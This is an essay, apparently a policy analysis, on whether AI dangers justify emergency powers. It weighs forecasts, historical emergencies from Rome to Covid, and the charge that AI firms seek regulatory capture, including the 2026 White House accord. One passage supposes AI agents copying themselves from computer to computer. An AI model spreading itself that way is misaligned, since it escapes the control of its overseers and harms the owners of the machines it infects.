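The six months that the 2023 pause letter asked for ended that September without a pause or a catastrophe. The signatories had not said that disaster would follow if nobody paused, so its absence is little evidence against the danger they described, although sceptics sometimes treat it as a failed prediction. Both state AI laws in the table took about nine months, which suggests that six months was too short if the signatories hoped legislators would use the pause.

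Some dates were real predictions. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. He was badly wrong. The *AI 2027* scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, projected that AI would by now complete software tasks that take people months. Naam finds that this overestimates the length of the real tasks AI can complete by a factor of more than 100. But Mowshowitz interprets METR's finding on the speed of AI research as several months ahead of the scenario.

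Cautious forecasters have also been wrong. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Political deadlines can mislead in the same way. In October 2025 the policy writers Anton Leicht and Dean Ball urged AI safety advocates to quickly accept a deal with Congress that would have combined federal rules for frontier AI with broad preemption of state laws. They argued that the advocates' bargaining position would weaken as public attention turned to child safety and jobs. Transformer editor Shakeel Hashim called it a terrible idea. A year later House Democrats were demanding an emergency session on frontier AI, and Republicans had lost both chambers. The advocates appear to have lost little by waiting, though Leicht and Ball could hardly have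 foreseen the attack on Hugging Face.

How much a period without catastrophe should change your mind about a forecast depends on how much risk it predicted. Suppose one forecaster gave a 50% chance of catastrophe within three years, another gave 1%, and you thought them equally likely to be right. After three years without a catastrophe, you should give the first only about a 34% chance of having been right. If the first had said 10%, you should still give them about a 48% chance. Many uneventful years may therefore do little to refute a warning of modest risk.

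Forecasts of extinction have all been wrong so far, but this doesn't show that the past was safe. Anyone looking back would find the same record however dangerous the past had been, because nobody would be left to record a correct forecast.

### Preparing for a wide range of dates

When credible dates run from next year to 2050, an average can be a poor guide. The opening section assumed error rates of 30% for a shortcut and 15% for a year of deliberation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance the danger is close, with a 5% chance of harm each month, and an 80% chance it is distant, with a 0.1% chance each month. The overall chance of harm within the year is then about 10%, and the shortcut is better if the loss from a lasting wrong decision is less than 0.68 L, where L is the loss from the harm.

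But 0.68 L is the wrong threshold whether the danger is close or distant. If it is close, the shortcut is better whenever a wrong decision would do less than about 3.1 L of harm, but if it is distant, that threshold falls to 0.08 L. If someone takes the shortcut now, there is a four-in-five chance that they will have doubled the risk of a lasting mistake to avoid a harm that had a 1.2% chance of arriving that year. Finding out how close the danger is before doing anything irreversible is therefore very valuable.

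Preparation is useful in both cases. Legislators can require incident reports, pay for testers, and debate in advance what evidence would justify halting a model. Much of this would be worth having even if AGI came in 2050. Preparation also makes it possible to pass laws quickly, and legislators who prepare get to choose what is ready when a crisis comes. Officials in Hoover's Treasury had worked on plans for the banks before Roosevelt took office, which is one reason Congress could pass the banking act in a day. The Justice Department had wanted some of the powers in the Patriot Act for years before it passed.

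Leicht makes a similar case in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*. He expects governments to consider drastic measures only after human-level AI has disrupted jobs and international relations, when they will be least able to think clearly. He thinks it is too early to settle policy on superintelligence, so governments should use the time before then to train officials, plan for job losses and widen other countries' access to AI. He says his argument doesn't apply if an intelligence explosion comes quickly.

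That exception is serious. If Hinton's year is right, a new agency might hire its first testers just as time ran out. The clearest sign that the danger was close might be the catastrophe itself, so waiting for better evidence could be useless. Even a quick public procedure may be too slow. In the close case, with a three-month procedure that errs 20% of the time, the shortcut is the better choice if the loss from a wrong decision is less than about 1.4 L, which includes the case where the mistake and the harm are equally bad.

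This calculation assumes that the shortcut always prevents the harm and that whoever takes it knows the danger is close. METR's researchers have seen some of the best evidence on how close it is, but the public and most legislators have not. Mowshowitz backs a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the material Anthropic redacted. A committee could issue a subpoena far sooner than Congress could pass a law.

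## What emergency rule has done in the past

If the danger from AI may be only a year or so away, it matters a good deal what a small body would do with the power to act at once. The error rates in the opening inequality were invented. Past emergencies are the closest thing to evidence about the real rates, and about how often governments give back emergency powers.

### Rome, Weimar, the atomic bomb and 11 September

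| Emergency | Power | Limit | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman dictators until 202 BC | Command over the other magistrates | One task, and six months at most | Dictators resigned |
| Sulla and Caesar, 82–44 BC | The same, plus remaking the constitution | No fixed term for Sulla; ten years and then life for Caesar | Sulla resigned; senators killed Caesar |
| Article 48 of the German constitution, 1919–33 | The president governs by decree and suspends rights | Parliament can cancel any decree | Hitler's dictatorship |
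| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | Secret spending and secret decisions | A few leaders in Congress knew | Congress created a civilian commission |
| American laws after 11 September 2001 | War and surveillance | Expiry dates on some surveillance powers | Congress made most of those powers permanent |

The early Roman Republic has the best record. A consul named someone else as dictator for a single task, such as winning a war, and dictators normally resigned once they had finished. Cincinnatus supposedly left his farm in 458 BC, defeated the enemy and went home after about two weeks. Roman historians recorded the story centuries later, so it may be partly legend. Many dictators also had more routine tasks, such as holding elections. Even so, Rome appointed dictators for about three centuries, and the surviving histories record none who kept the office by force.

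The Romans then appointed no dictators for 120 years. Sulla revived the office in 82 BC, just after winning a civil war. The law that appointed him set no time limit and ratified what he had already done, which included publishing lists of enemies whom anyone could kill. He resigned voluntarily within a few years. A generation later Julius Caesar held the office for eleven days, then for about a year, then for a ten-year term, and finally for life. The old time limit had worked while no dictator had an army that would back him against the state. By Sulla's time soldiers looked to their general for pay and land, and nobody in Rome was strong enough to force Sulla out.

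Article 48 of the Weimar constitution let the German president take whatever steps he thought necessary to restore public order. Friedrich Ebert, the first president, used it more than a hundred times, against attempted coups and during the hyperinflation of 1923. The republic survived, which advocates of emergency powers can fairly count as a success.

The safeguard failed in July 1930. The Reichstag, the German parliament, cancelled a budget decree, and Ebert's successor, Paul von Hindenburg, dissolved it and issued the decree again. In the election that followed, the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107. In 1932 the Reichstag passed only five laws, while Hindenburg issued some 60 decrees. In February 1933, the day after an arsonist burned the Reichstag building, he suspended civil liberties "until further notice", and the decree stayed in force until 1945. The Enabling Act of March 1933, which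 let Hitler's cabinet make laws, was due to expire after four years, but by 1937 the only members left to vote on renewing it were Nazis and their guests.

During the Second World War the American government built the atomic bomb almost entirely in secret. Harry Truman received his first full briefing on it 13 days after he became president. In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, sent the War Department a report opposing a surprise attack on Japan, which they expected to destroy trust in the United States and start an arms race. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island, and wanted the country's highest political leaders, not only the military, to consider its use.

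The Franck Report did not change American policy. Within days, four senior scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, told the War Department that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and there is no good evidence that Truman saw the report. Secrecy explains better than lack of time why so few people considered it, since Truman and his cabinet could have discussed it in the eight weeks before the United States bombed Hiroshima. Secrecy had a real justification while the bomb was unfinished, but it also limited discussion of how soon other countries could build one. The Chicago scientists and some senior officials thought other countries might catch up in only three or four years, while the general in charge of the project expected the Soviet Union to need about twenty. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

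Congress regained control of the project through ordinary politics. After public hearings and a campaign by the scientists, it passed a law in 1946 that moved atomic energy from the army to a civilian commission. The wartime secrecy rules largely survived, and so did the president's sole authority to order the bomb's use.

After 11 September 2001 Congress authorised the use of military force with no end date, and presidents later relied on that law to fight Islamic State, which did not exist under that name in 2001. Congress also passed the Patriot Act, which set an expiry date for 16 of its surveillance powers, but in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. One of the remaining two allowed investigators to demand business records, and the National Security Agency secretly used it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Most people, including many legislators who had voted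 to renew the power, learned this in 2013 from leaks by Edward Snowden, a contractor. A federal oversight board found no terrorism investigation in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015 and let the power lapse in 2020.

The expiry date did force Congress to vote, but for years most members voted without knowing what they were renewing.

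### The pandemic decrees of 2020

Covid-19 reached nearly every country within a few months, so researchers could compare how governments used their powers against the same threat. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) report in *This time is different?* that 99 governments, about half of the world's, had declared a state of emergency by 10 May 2020. They conclude that political advantage explains much of the pattern of declarations, and that many governments used the disease as a pretext to restrict journalists. The Serbian government banned gatherings of more than 100 people, then argued that the ban prevented parliament from meeting, so parliament did not vote on the emergency until late April, more than six weeks after it began.

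Other governments took emergency measures without declaring an emergency. Argentina's president issued some 50 emergency decrees this way, and India's government locked down the whole country without involving parliament. Statistics on declared emergencies therefore leave out much emergency rule. They would also leave out the order against Fable 5, which was based on ordinary export law.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, some countries left decisions to experts. In *COVID-19, The Rule of Law and Democracy*, Grogan (2022) drew on reports from 64 countries and found that executives dominated the response and often pushed parliaments aside. In the Netherlands, epidemiologists largely led the choice of measures, including limits on protest and worship. South Africa's government said it followed its advisory committees 95% of the time, but it also restricted criticism, even from committee members.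 Grogan objects that the advisers were mostly virologists and epidemiologists, although the measures also affected schooling, jobs and domestic violence. A panel of only AI engineers would probably have similar gaps in expertise.

The law professors Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg are more reassuring in *The Bound Executive* (2021). They examined the common claim that nobody can restrain the executive in a crisis, which Posner and Vermeule had made in a strong form, and found that courts, legislatures and regional governments in many countries did restrain it. Their account is compatible with Grogan's, since Grogan was looking partly for warnings. In *COVID-19 and democracy*, Sorsa and Kivikoski (2023) reviewed 94 articles from the first two years of the pandemic and found that democracy narrowed in most parts of the world, though usually only temporarily.

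Several governments gave up their emergency powers on schedule. Norway's government asked for a six-month law allowing it to override other statutes. Parliament cut this to one month and let a third of its members block any decree. It extended the law once, then allowed it to lapse in May 2020. In Portugal, a state of emergency can last only 15 days at a time. Parliament voted on each renewal that spring, and the emergency ended on 2 May.

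The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* describes a contrasting case in Hungary, which has had successive emergencies since 2015, over migration, then Covid, then the war in Ukraine, sometimes several at once. They often gave the government powers unrelated to the crisis. *Permanent Emergency* traces such cases to an "exit problem", in which constitutions set out who may declare an emergency and how, but include too little about how it should end. Norway and Portugal had solved that problem by making the powers expire unless legislators voted to keep them. V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg that rates the health of democracies, counted powers without a sunset clause and oversight as a violation of democratic standards during the pandemic.

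### Do emergencies damage democracy?

Individual cases cannot show how often emergencies end badly, because people remember failures such as Weimar better than cases that ended well, such as Norway. *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney 2019) therefore compared 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016. It found that democracy was 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. A revised version, *Autocratization by Decree*, raised the figure to 75%.

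They measured erosion with V-Dem's ratings, which draw on more than 3,000 experts, and allowed for other influences such as economic development and inequality. Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), their summary of the first version, reports 54 cases of substantial erosion or breakdown. Of the democracies where an emergency coincided with a serious decline, 86% later collapsed.

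A 75% increase in a small risk still leaves a small risk. If democracy began to erode in 2% of ordinary years, it would begin to erode in 3.5% of years under an emergency.

A more serious difficulty is that the cause may run the other way, because leaders who already want to dismantle democracy have more reason to declare an emergency. As an invented example, suppose 10 leaders in 100 want to dismantle their democracies, and 40% of them succeed whether or not they declare an emergency. Under the other 90, democracy erodes 5% of the time. If half of the first group and a fifth of the second declare an emergency, democracy erodes in 12.6% of the countries with an emergency and 7.3% of those without. Erosion would then be 73% more common in countries with an emergency, even though the emergencies had no effect.

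Lührmann and Rooney compare an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. Turkey fits both parts of the comparison. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government was already tightening its control over judges and the media before the failed coup of 2016. Under the emergency that followed, it purged the civil service and the courts, and rewrote the constitution to give the president sweeping powers. Good Authority reports more than 140,000 people dismissed and 40,000 jailed. The government probably could not have done all this so quickly without emergency decrees, but Erdoğan might well have achieved much the same result more slowly.

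The institute's study covers five countries chosen because their democracies had declined, so it cannot show how often emergencies are harmless. It does include one failed attempt at emergency rule. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk-yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Crowds gathered, parliamentary staff resisted and some of the security forces hesitated. The attempt collapsed that night, and Yoon later lost office.

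Emergencies that no leader planned help separate the effects of emergency powers from the motives of the leaders who use them. Peltz, in *The abuse of emergency provisions*, a conference paper on established democracies between 1973 and 2018, found a link between democratic decline and emergencies declared over man-made events at home, but no link for those declared after natural disasters. This suggests that motives matter more than powers, though a flood is also shorter and more local than a rebellion, and officials usually need narrower powers to deal with it. Peltz also found abuse less likely in countries with an independent high court and opposition parties able to investigate the government.

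In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (2022), Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali identified 115 of 853 emergency declarations, about 13%, as unlawful. They counted an emergency as unlawful if the government declared it improperly, exceeded its powers during it, or stayed in it too long. They found that autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies, and that unlawful emergencies were more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters. Surprisingly, unlawful emergencies were also more common where a second legislative chamber had to approve the declaration, possibly because a government that needs more approvals has more opportunities to skip one.

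During the pandemic the pattern for democracies reversed. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2026) found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies and where the rule of law was stronger. Strong courts may simply catch more violations. In August 2020, for example, New Zealand's High Court ruled that the first nine days of the national stay-at-home order had no proper legal basis, although it thought the restriction itself was justified.

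The 13% shouldn't be used as the real value of s, the chance that a shortcut produces a lasting wrong decision, because lawfulness is a poor measure of good judgement. New Zealand's unlawful order lasted nine days and probably saved lives, while Hungary's government rewrote its constitution so that it could lawfully do much more.

### Do extra powers save lives?

Bjørnskov and Voigt used natural disasters to test whether emergency powers save lives, which advocates can argue would justify a temporary loss of liberty. They scored each constitution on what it lets the executive do in an emergency, such as dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property or censor the media. Then they compared deaths from disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, adjusting for the number of people each disaster affected. More people died where the constitution gave the executive more power,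 and the power to suspend rights seemed to account for most of the link.

Some suspect that governments use disasters for other purposes. After a hurricane wrecked Santo Domingo in 1930, Rafael Trujillo declared martial law in the Dominican Republic, imposed "emergency taxes", and stayed in power for three decades.

Their result is only weak evidence that emergency powers cause deaths, because the link between the powers and deaths was no stronger where the government had actually declared an emergency. It should have been stronger there if using the powers caused deaths. Perhaps the countries that write such powers into their constitutions also tend to have worse building codes or less competent relief agencies, which the study controlled for only indirectly, through factors such as income. The safest conclusion is that nobody has shown that stronger powers reduce deaths in disasters. In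 the introduction to their book on states of emergency, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) themselves write that very little is known about how well emergencies work. Their finding that terrorist attacks become more frequent under a state of emergency has a similar weakness, since governments are likely to declare one when they expect more attacks.

Speed can save lives. If infections double every three days, a government that waits a week faces about five times as many. The United Kingdom's Covid-19 inquiry reported in November 2025 that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave. That figure comes from a model and depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved without an order. But ministers already had the power to close businesses and order people to stay at home by regulation, so the delay came from their hesitation over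 using it, not from Parliament.

The cross-country studies that Sorsa and Kivikoski reviewed disagree on whether democracies were slower to respond to COVID-19. One found that, among rich countries, the more democratic ones acted later, while two others found no real effect. A fourth found that autocracies had stricter rules before their first case, but democracies closed the gap within a week and then did more on health measures such as testing.

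Vaccines are the best evidence that governments can act quickly with good results. American regulators authorised the first Covid vaccine on 11 December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic code. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that vaccines prevented between 14 and 20 million deaths in their first year of use. A team that included the Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis published a much lower estimate in 2025, of about 2.5 million by late 2024. The regulators moved quickly without bypassing anyone. Congress had created the power of emergency authorisation years earlier and had paid for much of the work. The day before the decision, a panel of outside experts debated the trial results in a public broadcast and voted 17 to 4 in favour.

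Many early studies found that autocracies had suffered fewer Covid deaths, and some of the researchers credited those governments' freedom to act without debate. Martín-Martín, Correa and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*, reached the opposite conclusion. They calculated excess mortality for 80 countries in 2020, meaning deaths from all causes minus the average of the previous five years. After they adjusted for factors such as income, age, weight and climate, each extra point on a ten-point democracy index was associated with about 222 fewer excess deaths per million people. The average country had 923 per million that year.

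The results differ mainly because a death enters the official Covid figures only if someone diagnoses the disease and officials report it honestly. For example, a democracy might have 900 excess deaths per million and report 800 of them as Covid, while an autocracy has 1,500 and reports 400. The autocracy's reported death rate would be half the democracy's, although far more of its people died. Martín-Martín and colleagues cite an estimate that, across 137 countries, reported deaths in the first year would have been about 400,000 (13%) higher if every country had been fully democratic.

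Excess mortality has problems of its own. Calculating it requires good death registers, and only 10 of the 80 countries were authoritarian. It also includes deaths unrelated to the disease. Armenia had the highest figure, 3,377 per million, but it lost several thousand soldiers in a war that autumn, out of a population of about three million. Excess mortality was most strongly linked to democratic political culture, which may partly reflect how much people trust one another.

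The comparison also doesn't separate governments that used emergency powers from those that did not. Norway had the highest democracy score in the sample and also passed an emergency law. The study is therefore good evidence against the belief that autocracies handle crises better, but it doesn't show much about whether a democracy should use temporary emergency powers. Norway's example suggests that a democracy can use them if legislators keep control of them.

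### How far floods and epidemics resemble AI

Some AI emergencies would resemble an epidemic. If AI agents were copying themselves from one computer to another, the harm would grow with every hour of delay, and officials would need to isolate infected machines before they understood the problem. The emergency would also end once engineers had cleaned the machines. Powers like the ones Norway granted in 2020 would suit such an emergency fairly well.

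The comparison is much weaker for controls on frontier models. Health ministers in 2020 could count the sick in their own hospitals, and most of the scientists who advised them had no financial interest in the disease. AI companies build the systems that may be dangerous, hold most of the evidence about them, and advise the government on what to do. The warning about Fable 5, for example, came from one of Anthropic's own investors. The Manhattan Project is a closer precedent because the people who best understood the danger were also creating it. The Franck Report shows that insiders who disagree may have no effective way to be heard.

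Governments usually declare a flood emergency after the flooding has begun. An AI emergency of the kind Yudkowsky fears would have to be declared before the harm, on evidence that few people could check, which makes an honest mistake more likely and a false alarm easier to invent. The statistics are also discouraging, because man-made emergencies have the worst records. But many of those involved riots, coups and rebellions, in which leaders had opponents they wanted to arrest. An order that only withdraws an AI model gives a president less to use against rivals.

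It is harder to deal with the lack of a clear end, which Rossiter noticed with nuclear weapons. The 2001 military authorisation is a warning, because terrorism has no final day either. The order against Fable 5 did end, partly because it concerned two named models and a flaw that Anthropic could fix. If a president declared a general AI emergency, nobody could say what would have to happen for it to end.

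## Who gains power when deliberation is skipped

Emergency powers strengthen the people who run the government. Skipping public deliberation on AI may also strengthen the companies that build the models, because officials acting in a hurry depend on what those companies know. Critics call the likely result regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation towards its own interests. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation, partly because a government can keep new competitors out.

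Incumbents, the companies that already lead in building the most capable models, could gain by helping to write the rules, or because compliance costs them less than it costs their rivals. They could also gain from licences and security restrictions that close the market, or from a government's dependence on them as suppliers. A company may gain in one of these ways and lose in another, so evidence for one doesn't prove the others.

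### The charge of fearmongering

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used its model Claude in a spying campaign, and a US senator called for urgent regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." LeCun thought Anthropic was scaring the public so that openly available models would be regulated out of existence. A month earlier Trump's adviser David Sacks had accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, rejects the charge, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*.

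Critics of licensing make a similar argument. When OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested in 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models, the investor Marc Andreessen warned of "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from competition by startups. *Dấu ấn Mark Zuckerberg trong thỏa thuận AI của Nhà Trắng* reports that Vice President JD Vance has said calls for more regulation could be a "Trojan horse" for companies that would benefit from it. Some on the left share the worry. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

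Sacks answered Amodei's September call to slow down with "go ahead". In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI can slow down without anyone's permission because they have a duopoly at the frontier and claim that their lead is widening. He told them to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel" and to stop asking for an approval process that replaces product liability.

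The accusers have interests too. LeCun worked for Meta, which was giving away open models, when he warned that regulators might abolish them, and Sacks and Andreessen are technology investors. So the accusation needs checking as much as the alarm does, and parts of it are wrong. Anthropic had written in June that complying with federal rules should not give a company immunity from state liability law. Sacks's argument about the duopoly is better, because Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* finds that the two companies seem to earn most of the industry's revenue. But Google has kept releasing frontier models, so the two companies could not be sure that a slowdown would not hurt them.

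### Who advises on the rules

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how industry might capture American AI policy. They define capture as industry influence that makes policy harm the public interest, so a company giving officials good technical advice does not count. Of the experts, 15 named agenda-setting as a channel of influence, 13 named advocacy such as lobbying, 10 named influence over academic research, and 9 named companies' control of information.

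The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily. The first two are almost the opposite of what LeCun fears. The study records what informed people believe about influence, but doesn't measure how much that influence changed any law.

A later study has a similar limit. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues identified 27 patterns of corporate influence in news coverage of major AI events. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* compares the companies' techniques to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News articles can show that companies use these techniques, but they seldom reveal whether the techniques worked.

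Urgency makes companies' advice more valuable, because officials with a week to decide mostly have to ask the developers. Legislators with a year can hear from rival experts and commission their own tests. In the summer of 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea.

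Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, point out that a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA as it enforces laws that Congress passed. An AI version of FINRA without a statute and a supervising agency would copy only the part that the industry runs. They also cite the advocacy group Better Markets, which doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with that support.

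Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, found even the FINRA model too strict and raised concerns about it in a private call to Trump in August. The other option then under discussion in Washington was a voluntary ratings scheme like the film industry's. *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) describes a pattern in which proposals for binding reviews become voluntary after officials hear from industry. Trump's June executive order fits this pattern. He abruptly pulled an earlier version in May, and the one he signed was narrower and mainly voluntary, according to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026). But Trump already disliked regulation, so the sequence doesn't prove that lobbying changed his mind.

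### The accord of 29 September

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the clearest case of companies writing the rules for themselves. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported that the accord began at the state dinner for Xi Jinping on 24 September. *This is a start* (Stan, 2026) adds that Zuckerberg was sitting next to Mike Johnson, who had refused an emergency session of the House eleven days earlier. Zuckerberg talked to Johnson and then to Nvidia's Jensen Huang, and circulated a draft before the executives met Trump for lunch on 29 September. Huang and administration officials reportedly helped shape the text. The process took five days, with no hearing or public comment.

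Six executives signed with Trump: Amodei, Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but neither of their companies signed. Both rent out the computing power that much of the industry runs on, and Amazon's researchers had found the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards.

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists four layers of control that companies are expected to adopt: monitoring of their models for dangerous abilities, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee it all. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reports that the document has no legal weight, although Trump called it "morally binding".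 According to the document, it "may make sense to codify" these measures later.

Three months before Amodei signed the accord, his company, Anthropic, asked Congress for much more. The table compares the accord with the Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June.

| | Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Mandatory within six months of enactment; they publish their own review | Recommended; they report to the company's board committee |
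| Penalties | Fines that rise with revenue and repeated violations | None |
| Power to block a model | Several options, including through the courts | None |
| Status | A proposal, which only legislators could put into force | Agreed, but voluntary |

Defenders can say that the accord was better than nothing and that it led an administration that distrusted outside evaluators to endorse them. Sacks had dismissed their work as "pseudoscience". The accord would do harm if legislators treated it as a reason to go no further. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards, so they will have drafted the practices that Congress may one day codify. Whoever writes the first draft usually has an advantage, and here no one outside the industry and the administration had a formal chance to respond.

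### How the race argument helps incumbents

A company that already leads can gain just as much when officials remove rules in a hurry. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to override state AI laws and to protect developers' freedom to train on copyrighted work. It warned that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers have unrestricted access to data and American developers lack that freedom. Authors and publishers would have borne the cost of the copyright measure.

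Much of the benefit of overriding state laws goes to the largest developers. California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties only on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a startup gains little if Congress cancels those duties. Startups can reasonably fear other state laws, such as those on automated hiring, which also apply to small companies. The argument that 50 sets of rules would crush small businesses is therefore much stronger for those laws than for the frontier safety laws that Washington has also tried to override.

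The same companies have lobbied against rules while asking for them in public. Time magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had urged EU officials not to treat general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as inherently high risk, while Altman was touring the world calling for regulation. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's first frontier AI bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed. The bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

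Lobbying disclosures show that the new companies quickly increased their spending. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta spent over $24 million in 2024. These totals cover lobbying on every subject and don't show what positions the companies took.

Andreessen's firm and Brockman were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political group that launched in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules and the state legislators who wrote them. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. If strict rules simply protected incumbents, it would be odd for most of the incumbents' money to go to the side that opposes those rules.

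### The June thresholds

We can test the claim that compliance costs would shut out rivals by looking at which developers Anthropic's framework covers. It covers only those that exceed 10^25 training calculations and either $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending.

The calculation threshold alone would exempt few serious competitors. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip can do about 10^15 calculations a second. If it reaches 40% of that speed in practice, 10^25 calculations take about 7 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the final training run costs about $14 million, which many startups could raise. Small firms are exempt mainly because of the financial thresholds. According to Epoch AI, every dedicated model developer except OpenAI and Anthropic earned less than $1 billion a year in late 2025.

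A covered company would have to test its models for four catastrophic risks, publish a risk report every six months, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect its models from theft and pay for much of the outside evaluation. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) objects that audits are fixed costs, which "a large company absorbs easily and a startup cannot". It predicts that under a federal approval process based on model size, Anthropic would clear the threshold while startups would not. This misdescribes the June proposal, which would impose none of these duties on a startup below its thresholds.

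The objection is stronger for a company that is just large enough to be covered. If compliance cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, it would take 4% of a revenue of $500 million but only 0.04% of a revenue of $50 billion. A company with revenue of $499 million would pay nothing, but an extra $2 million in sales could add $20 million in compliance costs. It might limit its sales to stay below the threshold, or sell itself to a larger rival. Increasing duties gradually with revenue would reduce this problem, as would publicly funded evaluators, which Anthropic lists among its options.

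The exemption may also shrink. Anthropic expects the computing power needed to train a dangerous model to fall, and suggests that legislators may one day need a threshold based on what a model can do. An agency would review the criteria every year with advice from industry and others. If a company of 20 people could build a model that helped terrorists make a biological weapon, exempting that company would be hard to defend. Safety and competition would then conflict whatever the revenue threshold.

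Anthropic's defenders also say that the company has accepted burdens a cynical company would avoid. It asked for rules that would bind it immediately, and it refused uses of its models that the Pentagon wanted. This shows some sincerity, but it is weaker evidence about capture than the exemption. Stigler's theory predicts that an incumbent will accept a burden that falls harder on its rivals, so the effect on rivals matters more than the effect on Anthropic.

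### What happened after the GDPR

The best evidence on costly technology rules comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside companies that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and analytics. A week after enforcement began, the websites used 15% fewer of these companies for EU visitors and tended to keep the biggest ones. Concentration in the market rose 17%.

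Economists usually measure concentration by summing the squares of market shares. If three suppliers have 50%, 30% and 20%, the sum is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 0.38. If the shares become 59%, 28% and 13%, it is about 0.44, a rise of 17%. Google and Facebook gained most of the added share. By the end of 2018 the overall increase in concentration had faded, though it persisted in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely.

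Other studies found lasting damage to small firms. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues examined 4.1 million apps on Google's app store and concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of them and halved the entry of new ones. Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente estimated that companies exposed to the law lost about 8% of their profits. The loss was nearly twice as large for small technology companies, while the largest ones were relatively unaffected. Some of the apps that disappeared had probably been careless with people's data, which the law was meant to stop, so the decline wasn't entirely harmful.

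These results support the critics of universal licensing, since the GDPR applied to almost any business that handled Europeans' data. They give much less reason to expect the same effect from a law that binds a handful of companies. The GDPR favoured the largest companies for a time even though the EU had debated it for four years and given companies two more to prepare. Deliberation lets small firms object, but it doesn't guarantee that legislators will listen.

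### Licences and lists of trusted users

A licensing requirement can protect incumbents more completely than added costs can. Townhall cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major national carrier. Existing airlines could appear at every hearing, while passengers who might have used a cheaper airline didn't know they had lost that option.

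Anthropic's framework does not create a licence of that kind. It describes an agency that would act against a company after specific failures, such as a missing evaluation or a finding of significant catastrophic risk, and the company could challenge the decision quickly in court. Anthropic does, however, suggest exploring licences for evaluators. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors and that California will designate the organisations that verify AI risks, so someone will soon decide who qualifies for these roles.

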